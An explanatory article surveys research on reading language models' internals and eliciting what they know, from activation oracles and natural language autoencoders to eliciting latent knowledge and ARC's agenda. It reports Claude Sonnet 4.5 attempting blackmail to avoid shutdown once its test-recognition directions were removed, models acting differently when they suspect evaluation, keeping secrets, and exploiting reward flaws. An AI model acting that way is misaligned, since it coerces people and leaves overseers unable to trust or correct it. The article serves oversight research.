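With no special instructions, the model added the symbol to 91 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model's output had mentioned a suspected evaluation on 14 percent of the HarmBench prompts. The symbol therefore seems to mark questions that look like exams, and it may miss suspicion prompted by harmful requests, which matters most in a safety test.

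### Blackmail when the recognition is gone

The J-lens team used the blackmail scenario to test whether recognition changes the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as it read about the affair.

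The researchers removed the J-lens directions for about thirty words and word fragments related to testing, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

| Sonnet 4.5 | Says that the scenario is a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Testing-related directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 (7%) |

In the edited runs, the model treated the shutdown as real, and in a few it concluded that blackmail was its only option. This is the most direct evidence that recognising a test can suppress bad behaviour. However, the unedited model usually wrote that it was being tested, so it mostly did not withhold that recognition.

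The experiment compared the edited model with an unedited one. A model with an equal number of unrelated words removed would have been a better control, because some of the 13 blackmail attempts could come from general damage to the model's reasoning. In most of the edited runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

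## Asking a second model to read the activations

The natural language autoencoder consists of language models, one of which receives an activation in place of text and describes it in words. It helped auditors find a hidden motive and detected signs that Claude recognised when it was being tested. If a second model could describe everything in an activation, then anything missing from the original model's own answers would be due to that model rather than to the limits of language.

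### Putting an activation into a prompt

The earliest versions needed no training. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, researchers record an activation while a model reads a text. They then run a copy of the model on a question such as "What is the name of the city?", overwrite one of the copy's activations with the recorded one, and let the copy answer. This can work because the copy uses the same internal format as the original.

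LatentQA, also from 2024, added a training step in which a copy of the model receives activations from a conversation and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In each conversation, a chatbot follows a hidden instruction, for example to act like a pirate, and the correct answers come from that instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and with a task that needs no labels: predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation v, which the researchers add to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

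h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, v is scaled down to length 50 before the addition, so activations from any layer have a usable size.

They tried the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models. When someone demanded the secret word and the model refused, an oracle reading its activations named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool for reading internals. Models seem to retrieve the word while refusing more often than the earlier tools could show, though they may not need to retrieve it to refuse.

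According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), the main problems with these oracles are that they invent details, give many answers too vague to be wrong, and tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's answers were right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83 percent of the time, so the oracle had picked up information that was mostly lost when it chose a word.

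### Describing an activation so that another model can rebuild it

Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they already know. A question can also give an oracle enough information to produce a plausible answer without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of asking an oracle whether a model represents its user as Russian. Their natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor labels.

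It has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation h in place of one word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs an activation ĥ. Training tries to make the two activations match:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The modules first learn by imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to track to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to turn the lists back into activations. In early experiments without this stage, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

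The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and the descriptions that lead to the smallest errors get the highest rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its original style.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

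FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean‖²)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect rebuilding. If the squared distance between activations and their average is 1, and the squared distance between activations and their rebuilt versions is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Training by imitation alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

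Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, changed the related rhymes too, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. It switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit might only have promoted the word "mouse", but that can't explain another experiment, in which the prompt rewarded even numbers although the user wanted an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that a description can capture something the model uses, although the even-number behaviour was brittle and did not reproduce through Anthropic's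 public service.

Descriptions can also reveal something nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. In one conversation the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

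Many details in the descriptions are false. The account of the carrot couplet included a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. In the researchers' checks on ordinary texts, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested using another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When this was done throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to be vague. Doing it for a short period at the end instead improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

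### How much of an activation fits into words

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 may overstate how much of an activation a few paragraphs can describe. The reconstructor is a large network that can compute an activation from a description. If the description repeats enough of the original text, the reconstructor can process that text much as the original model did and arrive at a similar activation, whether or not the description explains anything. This also makes the FVE hard to compare with the much lower 10 percent of variance that Gurnee and colleagues could attribute to the J-space, since they only added up about 25 fixed directions.

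Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read activations at 12 positions. A method can therefore reach much of the autoencoder's score without describing any activations. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training made their descriptions less useful for working out when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving.

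Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation from its description tests only whether the description contains enough to pick out the right activation, as a number plate picks out a car without describing it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released autoencoder by using its reconstructor to compare descriptions. An activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a version with one false claim edited in only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is compatible with chance. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, so errors in them may have lowered that percentage.

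Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions of activations from Qwen 2.5 7B. Only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably worsened the activation rebuilt from the description. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain the topic. A description kept 89 percent of its score when it was paraphrased but only 4 percent when its content words were hidden, so the rebuilt activation seems to depend mostly on the text's general meaning.

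A verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false words reliably stand for something else. This happened in all five of Dingeto's standard runs with small models and artificial stories. For a story about Mia in a forest with a compass, the description placed her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction depended on both errors. Larger autoencoders show little sign of such a code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French, the FVE fell only slightly.

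### The objection that the verbalizer is guessing

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If an activation reveals that the text mentioned the United States, the verbalizer can name the dollar as the country's currency from its own knowledge, without finding it in the activation. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalizers' earlier successes required any information beyond the original text.

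In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received only the text, with no activations, and answered 64 percent of the same questions about currencies, sports and other facts correctly on average. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data also scored 64 percent, and Patchscopes scored 38 percent. These tests therefore couldn't show that a verbalizer had learned anything from the model's internals.

In one experiment, researchers trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, a process called text inversion. An ordinary chat model that saw only the recovered text did better than the LatentQA verbalizer on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could also be recovering the text internally and answering from that.

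For their third test, the researchers fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people, so that it had facts the verbalizer lacked. In one version, each person's traits fitted the stereotypes attached to their name, and the LatentQA verbalizer correctly named the person's favourite board game 42 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the traits among the people, it scored 1 percent. When they invented the traits too, both Patchscopes and the LatentQA verbalizer scored zero on every question.

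The activations did contain some of this information. In a larger set with at most ten options per trait, a linear probe, a far simpler tool than a verbalizer, averaged 25 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Both verbalizers still scored zero, even though the researchers had trained the LatentQA one on invented people too.

### How later methods answer it

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own invented people and shuffled traits. Their oracles named the right trait about 14 percent of the time on three open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy, and 35 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles' success with secret words also answers the objection fairly well, because the researchers trained them on the original model, before it had a secret. The word could not have come from the text or from the oracle's own knowledge.

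Some newer evidence uses activations that no text produced, so there is no original text to recover. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations to form analogies, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, though a verbalizer might still complete an analogy by itself.

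The autoencoder's success in the audit of the model that exploited supposed flaws in its reward program is harder to interpret. The autoencoder's training text contained nothing about the motive, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the verbalizer from the model under investigation, so its weights held the same hidden knowledge. It could have recognised a suspicious habit and supplied the motive from its own weights. That would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the motive. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. When the agents could search the documents that had taught the model about reward flaws, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

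Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent text inversion in training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. Together with other changes, this raised its average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is what guessing would score.

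A stricter test is whether the tools help to explain a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?*, which also introduced this test, gives the example of Gemma 3 27B misreading a line of code. The model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 conversations like this one and had it predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

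### What it costs to generate the words

A verbalizer may receive information from an activation and still fail to put all of it into words. Dingeto measured this in Pythia-160M, a very small model, after training it to keep 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations. The verbalizer had to state which of these words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, so a program could check every claim.

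Across 400 activations, there were 381 cases of a chosen word being present. The verbalizer made 252 claims, of which 112 were true. Its precision, the share of its claims that were true, was therefore 0.44, and its recall, the share of the present words that it found, was 0.29. Other versions of the verbalizer reached a precision of up to 0.63.

A new linear probe had an AUC of 0.99 on the same activations, meaning that it scored a present word above an absent one 99 percent of the time. AUC isn't comparable to precision, because absent words vastly outnumber present ones and even a low error rate produces many false claims. For a fair comparison, the probe can be set to find as many present words as the verbalizer did, which was 112. Its precision would then be about 0.80, with about 28 false claims compared to the verbalizer's 140.

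To locate the loss, Dingeto rebuilt the verbalizer to receive each activation in a richer form. The chosen words were then easy to read from the verbalizer's own activations just before it began to write, with a score of about 0.8, but the precision of what it wrote stayed between 0.56 and 0.63. A larger verbalizer and a direct reward for true claims didn't help either. Dingeto attributes the loss to the conversion into text, because an activation holds many words at once as overlapping directions, while the verbalizer has to write them one token at a time.

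This explanation comes from ruling out others, and the experiment favours the probe because Dingeto had trained the model specifically to make these words readable by linear probes, and the probe learned to detect each word from labelled examples. In a copy of Pythia without that training, only 6 percent of the verbalizer's claims were true. Still, missing information doesn't easily explain the loss between the verbalizer's own activations and its text.

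### Reading compared with asking

Asking a model directly is often a better way to get at stored facts than having a second model read its activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' test with invented people, the fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly, compared with 14 percent for the oracles. The oracles had only activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. Processing that sentence didn't require the person's favourite board game, so the fact may have stayed in the weights, whereas a question about the game prompts the model to retrieve it. The fine-tuned models' recall was also fragile, since they did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no ones.

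Reading a model's activations works better than asking it when the model won't answer or can't use the information. The secret word is an example of refusal. To test the other case, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about things that a chatbot has little practice in stating: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They worded each question 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than from the text. Its activations evidently carried information that it failed to use when asked. Part of the advantage may come from the autoencoder's training, which began with summaries by a stronger model. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen was with either method, so a more capable model may leave less of this information unused.

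A verbalizer may also show what a model represented at a particular moment more reliably than a follow-up question would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer with only one activation has less room to make new inferences than a model rereading the whole conversation, and that the verbalizer's training rewards a full account even if the original model would lie. They also warn that some content, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible for any verbalizer to put into words.

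Having to generate text probably makes direct answers less accurate too, since a model that answers a question must also turn activations into tokens. But the effect can't be the same for every task. Qwen3-VL-4B's yes-or-no answers about objects in photographs required only one word and were more accurate than linear probes. Listing everything in an activation is much harder, and an open question such as "What did you notice?" is closer to that task.

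Dingeto proposes using the verbalizer to suggest claims and a probe to check them. On the specially trained Pythia, the probe scored true claims above false ones about 96 percent of the time. For words outside the chosen 64, the special training gave no advantage, so this check works best for content that someone decided to look for before training the model.

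## Getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check

Dingeto could count a verbalizer's false claims because a program could check which of the chosen words had appeared. Most research on what models leave unsaid depends on a similar answer key. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, chose their models' secrets themselves. But an overseer may one day need answers from a model that has learned things no person can verify. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described and named this problem. The report was published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to keep very capable AI under human control. Latent knowledge is what a model's internals encode about the world, as opposed to what the model says.

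### The vault and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, often in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them.

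Suppose one sequence of actions replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve the plan. The predictor got the video right by predicting that a fake would be there. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still in the room and get a truthful answer, they would reject the plan. They could also install more cameras, but then they would be safe only if the system never found a way to fool every camera.

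The predictor produces videos, so its developers have to add a part that answers questions. Christiano and colleagues call this part the reporter, and it draws on the predictor's internal computation. The developers can train it on simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes where people are not sure.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The **direct translator** translates the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into words. The **human simulator** infers what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

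| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only scenes like the first two, because people would label the third one wrongly. If the developers label 1,000 scenes correctly, both reporters match every label, and training favours neither. If people mislabel ten of the scenes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still matches every label, but the direct translator disagrees with ten of them, so training favours the wrong reporter.

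The training data are consistent with either reporter, so training won't necessarily produce the human simulator. The outcome depends on which reporter a network learns more easily. The same ambiguity arises when developers train a chatbot to be honest on questions they can check, or to confess misbehaviour they already know about.

### One remedy and how it fails

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems overtake people, when there would be little time to find another.

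One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer disagrees with the label, while the direct translator agrees with it.

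But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter's answers would match every label the operator can supply, except where a trick also fooled the predictor. The vault's AI might later exploit a fact about transistors that no person knows. The imagined observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter would say the diamond was safe.

Giving the operator AI assistants would extend what people can label. But training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than producing an explanation that people can follow, so the predictor could still represent more than people can learn with similar resources.

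Most later experiments test the easier question of whether a method finds the truth in current models when the researchers already know the answers. Success in these experiments is evidence about average cases, but it is evidence about the worst case only if it would also rule out that the method found a good imitation of human judgment instead of the truth.

### Searching for truth without labels

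Training can favor the human simulator partly because people supply the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two copies, x+ ending in "Yes" and x− ending in "No". It records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" copies and the average "No" activation from all the "No" copies, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe p, which outputs a probability that the text is true, to make this loss small:

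loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
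| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers. The method can sort questions into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and kept the better result. This requires some knowledge of the right answers, though they describe a way to avoid that in principle.

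Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. A truth detector should stay accurate when the model is misled, but the evidence for this comes from a single model, because the misleading prompts hardly affected most of the others.

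### Many things are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, defines a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then (h − h)² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. So a probe that only detects whether a question mentions an animal has a perfect loss.

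"A person watching the video would say yes" is also a rule of this kind, so the human simulator satisfies the loss as well as the direct translator does. This makes the theorem relevant to the worst case, but it doesn't prove that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express every rule.

The researchers therefore looked at what training finds. They gave Chinchilla 70B, an older model, film reviews and asked whether each was positive. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods without labels did well. Then they randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the contrast-consistent probes did too, some of them perfectly.

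Opinions are common in real data, unlike "Banana" and "Shed". In another experiment, each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

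A third experiment avoids that explanation, because the prompt never states Alice's opinion of the text being classified. In the prompt's examples, she names each text's topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted Alice's wrong answer. The simpler methods still mostly gave the right topic.

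This experiment is the closest of the three to the vault, since the probes seem to have found what the model inferred someone else believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with stricter consistency conditions to have the same problem. People's beliefs are fairly consistent too, and representing the beliefs of many different groups would help a model predict internet text.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

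A probe trained with labels starts from known truths, but it may not follow the truth when the model gives a wrong answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and wrongly when it named Bob. Bob's errors follow rules. On addition problems, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

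They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. For Alice, the right answer and the model's answer were the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept giving the right answer when the name changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer, which the model was about to give.

To score the probes, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's they recovered:

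share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term is an AUC, the chance that a probe scores a true statement above a false one. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. These rounded figures put it about 76 percent of the way from floor to ceiling, and the paper reports 75 percent. Much of what the probes learned from easy questions therefore carried over to hard ones.

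Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Methods without labels are attractive mainly because they can learn from questions nobody can answer, but here those extra questions made the results worse.

The researchers also tried a detector for unusual activations. They used Alice's easy questions to define what was normal, and with the best probes the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. An overseer could use such a detector to tell when not to trust an answer, but not to find the right one.

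These results are good evidence that a model can keep an accurate representation of something it has learned to misreport, but they concern average cases. People know the answers to even the hard questions, so a probe that predicted what a well-informed person believes would have scored just as well as one that predicted the truth. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to give the right answers for Alice, which may have made those answers easier to find.

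### Labels that fit together

Newer methods without labels rely less on probes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which uses a model's token probabilities and is therefore closer to asking than to reading activations. It starts from a pretrained model, one without chat training, and a pile of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. It then searches for a set of "True" and "False" labels with a high score:

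score = α · Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The sum is high when the model could predict each label from the others. For four claims, if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises and each gets 0.6, the sum is −2.04. Contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true, lower the score, and α sets the weight of the sum relative to this penalty.

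The search begins by assigning random labels to about eight claims. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it. Because the model has already learned what "True" means, this method has a way to tell the two groups apart that contrast-consistent search lacks.

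| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence | With people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, the labels came from ordinary annotators and contain mistakes. In the other rows they are the benchmark's correct answers.

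The last row is the most relevant to the vault, because people could tell which of two blog posts a man had written only 60 percent of the time. The method brought out an ability that its human annotators lacked. Wen and colleagues also used a version of it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

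The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, which is reasonable because the model had no information about this preference. But in the vault example, "a careful person would think the diamond is safe" might be as prominent as "the diamond is safe", and labels based on either would fit together well.

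### How much the coherence adds

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a model given no examples and one given many correctly labeled examples. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so this gain comes from showing the model what the task looks like. Having the model label examples, then removing contradictions and putting the labels back in the prompt, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

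They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the task of choosing the better reply, its labels rose to about 75 percent accuracy during the search and then fell to about 46 percent, and without an answer key nobody would know when to stop.

Another problem with the result on common misconceptions is that Wen and colleagues' procedure used the answer key to detect contradictions. It separated the right answers to each question from the wrong ones without revealing which group was which. But one obviously wrong answer could identify both groups, so the 90.9 percent may be too high.

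Most of these comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 points, while the methods without labels improved less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model something new, whereas the methods without labels only bring out what it already has. They see no strong reason to expect these methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

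*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence helps. It treats a preference for coherent behaviour as a preference for simple descriptions, where the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. It proves that self-improvement works if the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the data. This condition is plausible for school maths but much less clear for facts that nobody has written down.

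### Stress tests

Several of the same researchers then built tests closer to real use. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting methods and probes, some using no labels and others using labels only for an easy task.

In one set of tests, the data contained another feature that the methods could pick up instead of truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the methods were tested on whether public statements, including politicians', were factually correct, nearly all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

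Real data may also contain very few examples of what an overseer is looking for. The researchers had the methods rank computer commands by whether they were malicious, after training on sets in which 99 or 100 percent of the commands were safe. No method that learned from those sets had an AUC above 0.75.

A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger did better, with an AUC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. This is easy-to-hard generalisation between tasks that have little in common except that both require judging whether something is true. But the same probe reached only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. People can also recognise these malicious commands, so the test doesn't show how the probe would do on attacks that people can't understand.

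The third problem is questions that have no right answer, or none the model can find. A good method should report low confidence on these. In a test that mixed maths solutions with political opinions, every method's confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the maths.

Combining several probes, or combining a method that uses no labels with one trained on easy questions, sometimes helped but never reliably. The researchers also ran some tests of a fix proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to remove distracting features before searching for truth. The results didn't change their conclusions.

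All these tests have answer keys, and none involves a model that tries to defeat the method, so they don't recreate the worst case. The failures still matter for that case, because a method that follows a character's opinion in a maths problem will probably also follow what a person would believe about the vault. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use the method where they have no answers to check it against. In 2026, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still listed eliciting latent knowledge among tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems that have public benchmarks.

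### ARC's search for explanations

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a more basic question. According to its *Competing with sampling*, its work in 2025 centred on understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs.

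Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* explains this as the claim that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

You can estimate how often a network gives a dangerous output by running it on, say, 10,000 random inputs and counting. But if the output occurs on one input in a million, there is a 99 percent chance that the sample will contain none. A model that answers honestly except in rare circumstances would pass this kind of test. A calculation from the weights might reveal the exception even if no sampled input triggers it.

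So far, the results are about much simpler things than language models. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on random mathematical problems, including one based on random logic puzzles. Researchers have also studied small networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, says the principle has led to many concrete technical problems and progress on them. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, lists what else the programme needs, including explanations that keep up with changes during training and a way to handle the inputs a real model receives.

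Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, and to use the explanation to predict when that behaviour will change. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such an explanation could also help with the vault. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but arrive at them in different ways, so explaining how a reporter produces its answers could show which of the two it is.

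This makes ARC's programme the most direct current attempt at the worst case, but ARC has not yet explained a trained language model. The programme depends on there being a good explanation for whatever a network does, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also depends on that explanation not being much harder to find than the network is to train, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

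## What the limits mean for oversight that relies on honest answers

Until someone can explain how a trained model arrives at its answers, the people supervising it will mostly have to ask. Suppose a company asks its coding model whether training has taught it to cheat on tests, and the model says no. That answer protects the company only if, in the case where the model does cheat, four conditions hold:

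1. The model represents the fact that it cheats.
2. This information can reach an answer to the question.
3. The model doesn't withhold it.
4. The answer follows the truth and not what the grader would believe.

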